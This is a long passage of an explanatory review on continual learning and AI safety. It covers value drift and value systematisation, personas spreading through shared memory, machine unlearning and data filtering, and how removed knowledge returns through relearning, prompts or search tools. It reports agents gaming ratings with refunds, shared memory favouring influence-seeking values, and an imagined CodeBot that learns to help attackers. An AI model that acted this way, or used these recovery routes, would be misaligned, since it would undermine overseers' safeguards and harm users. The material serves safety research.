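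O-LoRA, in the table above, is closer to that case. It gives each new task directions perpendicular to those that earlier tasks used, which limits catastrophic forgetting. Although it is meant to protect earlier tasks rather than safety, it more than halved successful attacks on Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 and nearly halved them on Llama. Average task scores fell from 59.1% to 55.7% on Qwen2.5 but rose from 54.2% to 58.8% on Qwen3.

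### Whether the agent's goals could change

All these experiments measure agents' behavior. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that learning on the job could also change their goals.

Incentives are one reason an agent's values could change. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and people who sell for a living often become better at manipulation. An agent that keeps learning from its job could similarly become whatever kind of agent scores well at it. There is good evidence that agents pick up habits this way. The service agent learned to give refunds for ratings, and Cursor's coding model learned to ask needless questions. But a habit of giving refunds does not show that the agent has come to value ratings for their own sake.

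*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* also describes *value systematisation*, the researcher Richard Ngo's term for the process in which an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of something simpler and broader. Utilitarians, for example, start with ordinary moral intuitions and end up caring mainly about total welfare. An assistant that has to help employees and protect their privacy will get requests where the two conflict. After enough of them, it might conclude that privacy only mattered as a way of helping people, and that it can ignore privacy when it gets in the way.

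According to the essay, conflicts between goals are one of several things likely to prompt such reflection. An agent may also face situations for which nobody has specified what people want, or change its view of how the world works. The philosopher Derek Parfit, for instance, concluded that there is less to personal identity than most people think, and inferred that it makes little sense to care greatly about one's own future and not at all about other people's. Developers may also encourage reflection. In its constitution for Claude, which sets out the model's intended values, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will endorse those values after careful thought. A frozen model loses its conclusions when the chat ends, whereas an agent with a memory can save them and build on them.

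Critics reply that an agent can think about how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worth reaching. The essay answers that planning already involves questioning smaller goals, so the agent will have the habit, but concedes that it may not extend to the most basic goals. The essay cites no experiment in which an agent systematised its values while learning on the job, and relies instead on analogies with people and the fact that saved conclusions last.

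The essay's remaining concern is that values could spread between copies of a model. This already happens indirectly, through chatbot personas that Adele Lopez has described, which persuade users to post prompts that bring out the same persona elsewhere. If many copies share a memory, a persona can spread without users posting anything. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, argues that some values are more likely to spread than others. An agent that wants long-term influence has a reason to write notes that shape later copies, while an agent that only wants to finish the current query does not. A shared memory could therefore come to favour influence-seeking values even if they were rare at first.

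There is evidence that the channel works. The character file from Moltbook changed the behaviour of models that had not written it, and the unsafe skills affected later sessions. However, the researchers copied the character file, and software reloaded the skills. No agent tried to pass on its values in either case.

### Replies and remedies

Researchers disagree about how likely deep change is. In a small survey that accompanied the essay, eight of nine AI safety researchers expected that agents that keep learning would reflect on their goals. Only three of seven expected this to cause significant drift in early transformative systems, meaning the first able to do most of the world's paid work. One respondent thought that an agent with a single settled goal would have little reason to change it. The organisers described the survey as low-effort, and with so few respondents it is better evidence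 of disagreement than of what experts as a group believe.

One proposed remedy is to repeat character training, which teaches a model the values and personality its developer intends. A company that updates weights every night could add a little of this training before redeploying the model. The closest evidence is the repair by Shao and colleagues, which recovered 3.25 of the 4.5 points lost on HarmBench. A little training after each update might correct the losses better than a single session at the end, but it might also leave a small part of the loss unrepaired each time.

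Developers can also limit how much an agent may change from its original version. The threshold δ is one such limit, but VISAGE covers only harmful requests, so an assistant could learn to always put helpfulness ahead of privacy and still refuse every request in the test.

A monitor could catch such a change if the assistant wrote it down in plain text. Monitoring works less well for the drift that Zhao and colleagues found, because each record was harmless on its own. To catch that drift, a company would have to check the mix of records in the whole store, for instance whether it contains any refusals.

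Learning after release could even help with safety. If an agent misbehaves in a situation its developer never foresaw, the developer could correct it quickly and the correction would last. However, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that a method that teaches skills well may not teach values as well.

According to the essay, AI companies are somewhat unlikely to publicly offer agents whose updates are both unlimited and unreadable, especially if safer kinds of learning are good enough for office work. The essay also predicts that open-source versions will appear anyway, and that if those are clearly more capable, companies will be under pressure to follow. Companies might also keep such agents for their own hardest research, where few outsiders would see how the agents' values were changing.

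## Removing a skill that has been learned

A company sometimes has to remove something its assistant has already learned. Suppose a customer asks the company to delete their data, which appears in 40 of the 4,000 worked queries from which the assistant learned the query language. Separately, the company's managers decide that the assistant should no longer be able to write queries that delete tables.

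The customer wants the company to remove the influence of particular data. The assistant should then be as it would have been without those 40 examples, and it should still be able to use the query language, since 3,960 other examples taught the same thing. The managers want to remove an ability, and no list of examples corresponds to it. An ability can come from records that nobody can identify, according to a survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*. A model pre-trained on text about ordinary database languages might work out how to delete a table even if the company had never shown it an example.

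Exact unlearning applies only to requests like the customer's. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so the definition compares all the models that could result:

*U*(*A*(*D*), *F*) has the same probability distribution as *A*(*D* without *F*)

Here *A* is the training procedure, *D* the data, *F* the part of the data to delete, and *U* the unlearning procedure. Approximate unlearning only aims to get close to this, and researchers have not agreed on how to measure closeness. The managers' request has no *F*, so the company can only use approximate methods and test whether the ability is gone.

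### The cost of exact deletion

The most direct way to satisfy the customer is to retrain the model without the 40 examples. In 2021, Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method that takes less computation, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. The company would divide its 4,000 queries into, say, four shards of 1,000, train a separate model on each, and combine the four models' answers to every question. To delete an example, the company would retrain only the model whose shard contained it. If the company had saved copies of that model during training, it could restart from the last copy made before the example was used, which saves half of the retraining on average.

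Deleting one example then takes about an eighth of the computation of a full training run. But if the customer's 40 examples are scattered at random, they almost certainly fall in all four shards, and the company has to retrain all four models. It would do better to keep each customer's data in a single shard.

More shards make deletion faster but leave each model with less training data. *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (2026) tested this on Covertype, a standard dataset for predicting types of forest. Going from 5 shards to 200 cut the time to retrain one model from 3.4 seconds to 0.026 seconds and lowered accuracy from 72.0% to 70.6%. The company also has to train and maintain more models, as *SoK* (2026) points out, and run all of them on every question. A language model can have billions of weights, and *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) concludes that methods like SISA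 are rarely practical for modern language models.

Another method is to log the training run in enough detail to replay it without the deleted data, as *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) does for models with billions of weights. This would take a lot of computation for an assistant that keeps learning during use through weight updates. Each update starts from the result of the one before, so deleting an example from March means repeating every update since then.

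### Choosing prompt examples so that deletion is cheap

Exact deletion is much easier when the assistant learns from examples in its prompt. The weights never change, so only the software's choice of examples depends on the data. After deleting data, the company has to make sure the software picks the same examples it would have picked without that data.

If the software picks the prompt's examples at random, it only has to draw a replacement when the deleted example was in the prompt. But on some tasks, a more careful choice gives better answers. One method turns every example into a vector, groups the vectors into as many clusters as the prompt needs examples, and picks the example nearest the centre of each cluster. Deleting any example, even one outside the prompt, can then shift a centre and change which example is nearest. To guarantee the same prompt it would have built without the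 deleted example, the software has to cluster the whole remaining dataset again.

Muresanu, Thudi and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearnable Algorithms for In-context Learning*, avoid most of this work with a method called ERASE, which rounds the centres to points on a grid. If the grid spacing is 0.05 and a deletion moves a centre from 0.512 to 0.508, both round to 0.50 and the choice stays the same. In a dataset of *N* examples, the chance that one deletion changes a rounded centre is at most proportional to 1/(ε*N*), where ε is the grid spacing. Clustering again takes time proportional to *N*. The expected cost of a deletion is therefore proportional to

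(1 / (ε*N*)) × *N* = 1/ε

*N* cancels out, so deletion takes the same amount of computation whether the dataset has a thousand examples or a million. The size of the model doesn't affect it either. A coarser grid reduces the computation but makes the clusters less accurate. With the grid spacing the researchers used, ERASE did better than clustering without rounding on three of four tasks.

The saving has a price, because the model has to read the examples again with every query. Muresanu and colleagues therefore calculate how many queries a company can answer per deletion before prompting costs as much as fine-tuning and retraining. Let *U* be the cost of a deletion and *I* the cost of a query. The subscript *M* stands for the method under study, and SISA here means SISA with a single model, which is ordinary fine-tuning. The two totals are equal after *C* queries if *U*_M + *C* × *I*_M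 = *U*_SISA + *C* × *I*_SISA, so

*C* = (*U*_M − *U*_SISA) / (*I*_SISA − *I*_M)

In a made-up example, a deletion costs 1 with prompting and 1,000 with retraining, and a query costs 1.2 with prompting and 1 with the fine-tuned model. The break-even point is then *C* = (1 − 1,000) / (1 − 1.2) = 4,995 queries per deletion, and prompting is cheaper below that.

The researchers measured the computation required with LLaMA, a model from 2023. The table shows the number of arithmetic operations for one task, judging whether sentences about sport are plausible.

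| Method | One deletion | One query | Break-even queries per deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71 trillion | 7.0 billion | (baseline) |
| SISA with four models | 14 trillion | 27.9 billion | 2,700 |
| Two examples in the prompt | Almost none | 20.7 billion | 5,200 |
| Four examples in the prompt | Almost none | 34.5 billion | 2,600 |

The 5,200 figure is close to the invented result only by coincidence, since two examples nearly triple the cost of a query here. Longer examples lower the break-even point. On a dialogue task, the reported costs imply a break-even point of about 440 queries.

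An assistant that answers 1,000 queries a day and gets one deletion request a month handles about 30,000 queries per deletion. Based on the sports figures, retraining would take less computation at that rate. If the company can save up requests, retraining takes even less computation per deletion, because one run can cover them all. With 100 deletions per run, the break-even point falls to about 100 queries per deletion. Prompting is best for a rarely used skill whose data people often ask to delete, provided a few examples are enough to teach it. ERASE matched fine-tuning on several of the 15 tasks tested, but not all.

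### Whether an ability is gone or only hidden

To remove the ability to delete tables, the company has to change the weights without knowing which data to leave out. The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse, adjusting the weights to make the model worse at examples of the unwanted ability, often while training it normally on material it should keep. Another common method, RMU, pushes the model's internal activity on unwanted subjects towards a fixed random vector and keeps its activity on other subjects roughly unchanged.

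Such methods can look very successful. Xu, Du and colleagues describe one, ToolDelete, which they classify as removing an ability rather than data. It made a model forget how to use a fifth of its tools. The model's score on tasks that needed those tools fell from 75.7 to 28.7, while its score with the other tools stayed at about 73.

A low test score after unlearning doesn't show whether the ability is gone or only hidden. To find out, researchers train the model a little more and see how quickly the ability returns. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) used gradient ascent to make a model called Yi-6B forget research abstracts and computer code over 100 successive requests. Its accuracy on the removed material fell from 78.9% to 9.1%, and its accuracy on material it was supposed to keep fell from 65.5% to 6.2%. After brief retraining on the removed material alone,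 the scores rose to 80.0% and 65.0%. That retraining could hardly have taught the model all the material it was supposed to keep, so much of what it seemed to have lost must still have been in the weights.

When the researchers made the steps six times larger, the damage was permanent, but the model became useless, with accuracy near zero on everything.

Tests of dangerous knowledge gave similar results. In *Where, What, and How to Forget* (Das and Roy, 2026), gradient ascent lowered Qwen3-8B's score on a biology test from 64.8% to 38.9%, but the model lost about an eighth of its general performance. The paper's own method, which changes only the parts of the model that matter most for the ability, lowered the score about as much and kept 95.8% of general performance. It also made the ability slower to return, but enough further training could still restore part of it.

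Further training can restore a removed skill even when the training data is unrelated to it. In *DurableUn* (2026), after gradient ascent had removed data from a model, 50 training steps on 200 unrelated examples raised its accuracy on that data from 2.8% to 43.6%. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on 400 ordinary instructions brought the success rate of harmful requests back to about 40%, and recommends its method only for models that nobody will train further. An assistant that gets weekly weight updates is a bad candidate for the method, since training on harmless queries could restore what the company removed.

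A company that controls the weights can respond by removing the ability again after each update. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) found that none of the methods it tested prevented fine-tuning from restoring the ability, and that nearly all of the biology score returned within 200 steps. However, the paper's own method produces a fixed change to the weights, which a company can add again with little computation after every round of training. Repeating the removal doesn't help once someone else has a copy of the model.

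### A fairer test of removal

A quick recovery could also mean that the subject is easy to learn, so the unlearned model should be compared with one that never learned it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison using small models (254 million weights) trained on Wikipedia. A model that had learned biology and then unlearned it with RMU needed 13 million tokens of biology text to get back to its original level. A model trained without articles on biology and related subjects needed 92 million. By this measure, RMU had left most of the knowledge in place.

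Shilov and colleagues also tested a way to prepare a model during training for the later removal of a subject. They reserved some of the model's neurons and attention heads for biology. Text labelled as biology could change only the reserved part, and the rest of the model learned from other text with the reserved part switched off. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero. The model also needed 92 million tokens to relearn biology. The method slowed general training by about 6%, and developers have to decide before training which subjects they may want to remove.

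Some methods applied after training also resist relearning better. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) attributes the usual weakness to methods that mainly change the strongest patterns in a model's internal activity. Relearning easily reverses those changes, while changes to weaker patterns largely survive. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) tested unlearned models by retraining them on a tenth of the removed data. With the best method, the data remained almost as hard to extract as from a model that had never seen it. *RepSelect* (2026) reports that its method reduced the probability of unwanted answers, measured after relearning, by 4 to 40 times as much as the best earlier method did.

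The *RepSelect* figure is for single tokens, and on one test their probability fell by only 13%. If every token in a 50-token answer became 13% less likely, the probability of the whole answer would fall to 0.87⁵⁰, or about 0.1%, of its original value. But that calculation is for one exact wording, and a model can express the same answer in many ways.

Xu, Yue and colleagues also found a case where removal seemed permanent. Accuracy fell from 78.9% to 27.8% on the removed material, and by 14 points on material the model was meant to keep. Retraining raised accuracy on the removed material only to 31.5%, but they retrained the model on unrelated data. In their main experiments, retraining on a tenth of the removed data had been enough to restore performance.

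Most current methods hide a skill more than they remove it, and the exceptions have held up only against particular tests. Much of the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions and memorised text. Researchers have tested the removal of practical skills much less, and a model that knows less biology may still be able to carry out a procedure. Removal can also have side effects because it is a form of narrow training. Xu, Du and colleagues cite work in which removal made models misaligned.

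*In-Context Unlearning* (Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju, 2024) describes a weaker option for companies that can't change a model's weights. The company puts the examples to be forgotten into the prompt with altered labels, next to other examples with correct ones. This makes the model less confident about the forgotten examples, as if it had never trained on them. The paper suggests using this as a patch until the company can release a retrained model. The effect lasts only while the examples are in the prompt, so the company has to keep the data it was supposed to delete.

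### Why deleting a file may not be enough

If the assistant learned from stored text, the company can delete the text. But agents write new memories from old ones, so a lesson can remain after the note that first recorded it is deleted. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a secret code. A model received the code, the software copied it into a summary, and the researchers deleted the original message. They could then recover the code with a single question in about two thirds of cases. Models that had never received the code produced it in none of 400 cases.

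A model can reconstruct the code even when no complete copy survives. When the parts of the code were in separate records, along with a rule for combining them, three models reconstructed it in 62% to 99% of cases. Deleting every record derived from the original message reduced this to zero, but the researchers had a complete list of those records, which a company may not have.

Copies of deleted text also remain in places an assistant cannot see, such as unused database pages, search indexes and backups (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026). In the memory system mem0, the delete operation wrote the old text into a history table. After ordinary deletion, an attacker with access to all the files could recover 70 of 71 secrets. *Forget the Lineage* proposes encrypting every memory with a key that depends on the keys of everything the model was reading when it wrote that memory. Destroying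 one message's key then makes all the memories derived from it unreadable, including those in backups, without anyone having to find them.

This also destroys memories that had nothing to do with the deleted message. If a company deletes a share *p* of its messages at random, a memory written from *f* messages survives with probability

(1 − *p*)^*f*

If 1% of messages are deleted (*p* = 1%), a memory written from four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, but one written from 100 messages has only a 37% chance. In the experiments, deleting 1% of messages destroyed 3.8% of memories when the model wrote from four messages at a time, and 73.0% when it summarised whole sessions. The model can rewrite the lost memories from the remaining messages with one run per affected session, which is far less work than retraining. A company that expects deletion requests should still have its assistant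 take notes on a few messages at a time, so that each deletion destroys fewer memories.

Tracing and deleting every copy of a fact doesn't remove it if other records imply it. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) planted 456 secrets in long conversations and spread indirect evidence for each over about eight sessions. After they deleted every statement of a secret and everything derived from it, models given the remaining evidence could still infer 85–99% of the secrets. A model then chose ten more messages to delete for each secret, but 39–76% of the secrets remained recoverable, even though five well-chosen deletions would always have been enough.

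An assistant can seem to have forgotten something when its memory still holds the answer, so a company that checks a deletion only by asking the assistant can be badly misled. In one of the memory systems, the assistant recovered only 8–11% of the secrets through its own search after these deletions, while the surviving records contained enough information to recover 41–46%.

These studies deleted facts, but *OBLIVION* (Shan, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested the removal of skills. It removed a skill from an agent's official list but left traces in places such as old transcripts, archives and memory entries. The skill could be rebuilt from these traces in all 88 simulated test cases. Cleaning up the traces and blocking attempts to reinstall anything derived from them reduced this to 10 cases, without blocking any of the harmless tasks. The researchers designed the cases to contain usable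 traces, so the results don't show how often a removed skill would be left recoverable by accident.

Routine maintenance of a skill library can spread a lesson beyond its original file. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes a system in which software merges new skills with similar old ones and promotes the most useful to standing rules, which go into every later prompt. If the rule for deleting tables started in one file, was merged into a general file on database maintenance and then became a standing rule, deleting the first file would have no effect.

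Deletion tests sometimes show that the model never needed the skill file. *Beyond Gain* (2026) cites a test of 49 public skill files for software engineering, 39 of which did not raise an agent's pass rate on its tasks. Deleting such a file is unlikely to remove an ability, though it may remove a bad habit that the file encouraged.

A skill is hardest to remove when it has been trained into the model's weights. Deleting the file does not remove the skill if the company has used context distillation to train the file's contents into the model, or has fine-tuned the model on queries it wrote with the file's help. Xu, Du and colleagues describe an attempt to remove medical information from both a model's memory store and its weights. Afterwards, searches of the memory store never returned the deleted entries, but the model still answered 73% of the questions about them correctly.

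## Whether a removed or withheld skill can come back

Suppose the company succeeds completely, so that its assistant is exactly what it would have been had it never learned to delete tables. An employee can still paste the manual's page on deletion into the prompt, where the assistant can read it. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue from cases like this that even exact unlearning can't stop people from using a model for a forbidden purpose.

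### Describing a tiger to a model that has forgotten tigers

In their harmless example, a model knows that an animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, that a big striped cat is a tiger, and that a big striped animal that gallops is a zebra. Even if the developer completely removes the concept of a tiger, the model still knows every feature of a tiger, because it needs them for cats and zebras. A user can make up a word for a big striped cat and ask about that instead. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove "striped" as well, and the model could no longer recognise zebras.

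Write *M* for the original model, *M*′ for the model after unlearning, and *x* for a question about the removed subject. The claim is that, with a suitable description *d* in the prompt,

*M*′(*d*, *x*) ≈ *M*(*x*)

A better unlearning method would not help, because the best it could produce is a model that never saw the data, and that model can still read *d*. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also have to filter what goes into the model and what comes out. They exclude privacy from this argument, because a company that deletes a customer's address has done what the customer asked, even if an employee later types the address into a prompt.

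The argument assumes that the model still has the pieces and can reason well enough to put them together. Someone also has to supply the description. One line is enough to describe a tiger, but a person who doesn't understand a difficult procedure may not know what to describe. The paper reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how much description a given skill would take.

*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tested models after approximate unlearning and recovered some of the removed facts without giving the models any new information. Questions that needed several steps of reasoning often worked better than direct ones, apparently because unlearning had blocked the direct route to a fact but left related facts in place. A company that tests only with direct questions would therefore overestimate how well the removal worked.

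### Leaving a subject out of the training data

The closest real case to perfect unlearning is a model whose developer kept the subject out of its training data, which is called *data filtering*. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without text on biology relevant to biological weapons. They tested the models on that subject with a public set of harmless stand-in questions. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pre-training documents. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on other subjects. On the withheld subject, they did no better than chance when the test scored each possible answer without showing the alternatives.

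The researchers then trained the filtered models on the withheld subject. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after pre-training could withstand. Training on unrelated encyclopedia articles did not bring the knowledge back at all, whereas a little unrelated training can restore what a developer removed through unlearning.

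Filtering did much less to stop models from using information in their context. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then gave the models they tested the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models answered well. Some filtered models had also undergone circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity on a forbidden subject and leave its activity on other subjects alone. These models resisted answering correctly even when given the abstract. But no defence held when the researchers trained the models further and also gave them the abstracts.

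The open-book questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so the result shows that a filtered model can find an answer in a text, but not that it could learn a whole field from its prompt. The models were also small and had not been trained as chatbots, and the questions tested facts rather than practical skills.

Filtering may also work only for knowledge. Other teams removed toxic text from training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into giving harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise facts come from a small number of documents, which a developer can remove, while a tendency such as complying with harmful requests doesn't depend on precise facts. If so, filtering could keep an assistant from learning a query language but not from being willing to delete things when asked.

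### What it costs to put the knowledge back

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep models from learning medicine by filtering individual words and phrases, rather than whole documents, out of the training data. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computation. When they filtered whole documents, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computation. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models.

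That trend may not continue. GPT-2, an early language model, learned basic French from the bits of it quoted in English documents. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might likewise learn a dangerous subject from the few examples that a filter misses.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added a second layer of protection to filtering. After every 50 steps of pre-training on filtered text, they took one step of gradient ascent on medical documents that the filter had removed. They then measured how much medical text each model needed before it could predict medical articles as well as a model trained on unfiltered text. The table gives their results for models with about 1 billion weights.

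| Method | Medical text needed (tokens) |
|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning with RMU | 0.15 million |
| Filtering words and phrases | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents and suppressing the subject during pre-training | 2.09 million |

Suppression multiplied the amount by about 20, compared with about 3 on the smallest model. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the original pre-training, which used about 20 tokens per weight, or roughly 21 billion in all.

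These figures seem to conflict with those of O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered models did not recover the withheld knowledge for up to 305 million tokens. The models and subjects differ, but the conflict is probably also partly due to how recovery was measured. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by picking up their vocabulary and style, whereas answering a question usually requires knowing a particular fact. In Glarou and Jaggi's tests, the suppressed models were still worse than the filtered ones on medical questions long after they had caught up with the unfiltered model at predicting articles.

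The computing needed to restore a withheld skill costs little. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) withheld viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. Further training on the withheld data restored almost all of the lost performance, for at most about $80 of computing. They estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100, if suitable data were available. O'Brien and colleagues also think data is likely to be the main obstacle, and note that the public dataset and questions they used cost more than $200,000 to make. Filtering therefore protects most against people who have neither the data nor the expertise to assemble it.

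### When the model can look things up

A model that can search can look up removed information itself, without anyone supplying it in the prompt. In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a common unlearning method called NPO to remove facts about public figures from a model with 4 billion weights, then gave the model tools such as web search. They scored its answers from 0 to 100 by how much of the correct answer they contained. Unlearning lowered the score from 57.7 to 44.6, and adding tools raised it to 68.6, above the original model's score without tools. In a similar test on the contents of books, the score fell from 37.9 to 9.7 after unlearning and rose to 29.8 with tools.

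Turning off the tools would prevent this, but it would also make an assistant useless for much of its work. Chen and colleagues instead gave the model further training with simulated tools. They rewarded it for declining questions about the removed people and penalized it most for revealing the fact in its final answer. They also rewarded correct answers to other questions, so that it would not learn to refuse everything. This lowered the score with tools from 68.6 to 47.5, still slightly above the score without them. The model's score on related questions it was supposed to answer also fell, from 60.6 to 55.8. The training taught the model to refuse, but it can still find the fact with a single search, so the protection depends on the model continuing to refuse.

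Some unlearning methods accidentally stop models from using information in their context. Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, removed facts about invented authors from two models with six different methods, then put the facts back into the prompt. All six methods made the models worse at using those facts, and RMU did the most damage. After RMU, the smaller model scored 0 on a scale from 0 to 1 even with the correct answer in its prompt, and it often wrote strings of meaningless syllables. After NPO, it scored 0.81, so it could still use most of what it read. This fits the finding that models treated with NPO recover facts through search.

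Whether such damage is a fault depends on why the company removed the information. If the customer whose data the company deleted later types an address into the chat, the assistant should use it. But the managers would rather the assistant not use the page on deleting tables, even if an employee pastes it in.

Peng and colleagues wanted models to use what people give them, so they added a third term to the usual training objective. Training makes this quantity small:

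−λ_f *L*_f + λ_r *L*_r + λ_c KL( *p*_new(· | *q*, *c*) ‖ *p*_old(· | *q*, *c*) )

*L*_f is the model's error on the facts to remove, and the minus sign means that training increases it. *L*_r is the error on the facts to keep. The last term measures how much the new model's answer to question *q* differs from the old model's when the removed fact is in the context *c*. The three λs set the weight of each term.

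With the extra term, RMU's scores when the prompt contained the fact rose from 0.00 to 0.99 on one model and from 0.05 to 0.97 on the other, and neither model could yet recall the facts unaided. With NPO, unaided recall rose a little, from 0.19 to 0.25 and from 0.14 to 0.20.

The drawback is that this training deliberately preserves the weakness that Shumailov and colleagues describe, since the model can use a removed fact as soon as somebody supplies it. The company would want the extra term when it removes the customer's data, but not when it removes the model's ability to delete tables. Leaving the term out is not dependable protection either, because a model that writes nonsense about a subject may write sensibly about it again after a little retraining.

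### Reinventing an algorithm

A model might also work out a removed skill without looking it up. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 20 classic algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network. The researchers used reinforcement learning to make three models stop revealing each algorithm when asked, typically by rewarding readable answers that gave nothing away. Afterwards, the models revealed nothing in 90–96% of test questions on average.

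The researchers then gave each model programming problems that could be solved within the time limit only by using the missing algorithm or something equally fast. The model could run its code and revise it after a failure. It had 128 attempts per algorithm with no hint, a hint about the general idea, or a step-by-step explanation in words. The table shows the average success rate and, in brackets, how many of the 20 algorithms the model recovered at least once.

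| Hint | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1% (10) | 6.6% (6) | 35.2% (11) |
| General idea | 38.8% (13) | 13.3% (9) | 40.5% (14) |
| Step by step | 72.5% (20) | 46.6% (16) | 73.2% (20) |

Nine of the algorithms were never recovered by any model without hints. One of them was Strassen's fast method for multiplying matrices, which Gemma got right in 88.3% of attempts when given the steps. This supports the view that Shumailov and colleagues' argument holds for procedures as well as facts. A hint about the general idea helped each model recover only three or four more algorithms, which shows that a description has to be fairly complete to help with the hard cases.

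Comments on its failed programs kept Qwen3-4B-Thinking trying, but did not help it recover more algorithms. Without comments, its later attempts became shorter and it often gave up. Comments from a copy of itself raised its success rate from 20.5% to 30.1%, and comments from a stronger model raised it to 36.6%. It recovered ten algorithms in all three cases.

Zhao and colleagues treat the success rates as an approximate upper limit on how well these models can invent algorithms, because unlearning may have left traces of the originals. The rates could also be too low, because unlearning damaged other abilities. After Gemma unlearned the inverse Burrows–Wheeler transform, an algorithm used in decompressing files, its score on competition mathematics fell from 82.2% to 45.6%. Success also depended partly on familiar cues. When the researchers stopped four unaltered models from writing the algorithms'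 names, the models' success rates fell by an average of 23.2 percentage points.

These results are weak evidence about the most capable models. The two Qwen models are the same size, yet without hints one succeeded more than four times as often as the other. If a difference in training matters that much at a fixed size, nobody can extrapolate from models with 4 to 12 billion weights to much larger ones that reason for hours and use tools. The only test that included larger models blocked names, which left their knowledge in place.

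Zero successes in 128 attempts also doesn't show that a model can't do a task, because a model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 28% chance of failing all 128. A developer who withheld a dangerous procedure from a frontier model would have to test that model, with many more attempts, to learn whether it could work out the procedure.

### What withholding still achieves

Withholding knowledge protects best when a model is frozen, has no search tools and stays on its developer's computers. Users can't retrain it, so they have to put the missing information in the prompt, which means they must already have it. The model can still help them understand and apply it. Rathi and Radford expect that a model without the knowledge would have to reason at length before answering, which would give a monitor more text in which to notice a harmful request. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone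 with suitable data can retrain the model, and withholding only makes the skill more expensive to restore.

If a model can search, the protection from removing or withholding a skill depends mostly on what the search tool can find. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if the tool can find harmful information, a person could use it without the model. This is less reassuring when the model is an agent that can read a hundred papers and combine their findings, because few people could do that themselves.

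A developer that controls the search tool can make use of the open-book weakness. It can keep a subject out of the model's weights, put the material in a separate database, and let the same model search that database only for trusted users, such as doctors. Rathi and Radford suggest a similar division, with a filtered model for the public and a complete one for trusted users. They found that most of the benefit of filtering comes early in training, so a developer could make the complete version by training the subject back in, which would take much less training than starting again.

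Withholding material from training protects least when a model keeps updating its weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, training on unrelated text did not restore the withheld subject, so learning from ordinary office work probably would not either, but training on the subject itself would. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that a frozen model can take in and combine only a limited amount of withheld material in its context, while an agent that keeps learning could absorb all of it over time. Filtering would then protect such an agent little better than it protects a model with published weights. The essay makes the same point about information on how developers monitor their models, which an agent could learn at work even if the developer had filtered that information out of the training data.

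How quickly this would happen is uncertain. Suppose a thousand users share one model, and each gives it 1,000 tokens a day on a withheld subject. The model would pass the 2.09 million tokens in *DETER* in just over two days, but would take ten months to reach the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*. Screening the lessons would slow the process, although someone could get some of the material through by spreading it over many harmless-looking examples. Lessons stored as text would be easier to screen and delete.

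The managers who worry about deleted tables can more simply give the assistant a database account without permission to delete them. The database will then reject the command however the assistant learned to write it. A model can give dangerous advice without any such permission, so to prevent that, a developer still has to rely on limiting what the model knows and can look up, and on its refusals.

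## Testing models that learn after the test

Before releasing a model, developers can test what it knows and what it refuses to do, but the results apply to the model people use only if nothing important changes afterwards. A frozen system meets this condition, so one round of tests can apply to millions of conversations.

Testing a model before release fails if the model learns from its users, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out. The model keeps changing after the evaluators write their report, so people use versions that the evaluators have never seen.

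### How CodeBot outgrows its tests

The Initiative illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot, whose weights change when users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. In tests before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with exploiting known security flaws, and writes secure code by default. Six months later, these results may no longer hold.

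Some of CodeBot's users are security researchers with good reasons to discuss flaws. CodeBot gets better at exploiting flaws as it learns from these users, although nobody set out to teach it that.

When CodeBot refuses, other users object that they need the code to test their own company's defences. Most of them are telling the truth, so CodeBot learns that people who object are usually legitimate, and it refuses less often. User feedback can't correct this, because an attacker who gets working malware is satisfied too. If 98 of 100 users who object are honest and CodeBot helps all 100, the record shows 100 satisfied users and no attacks.

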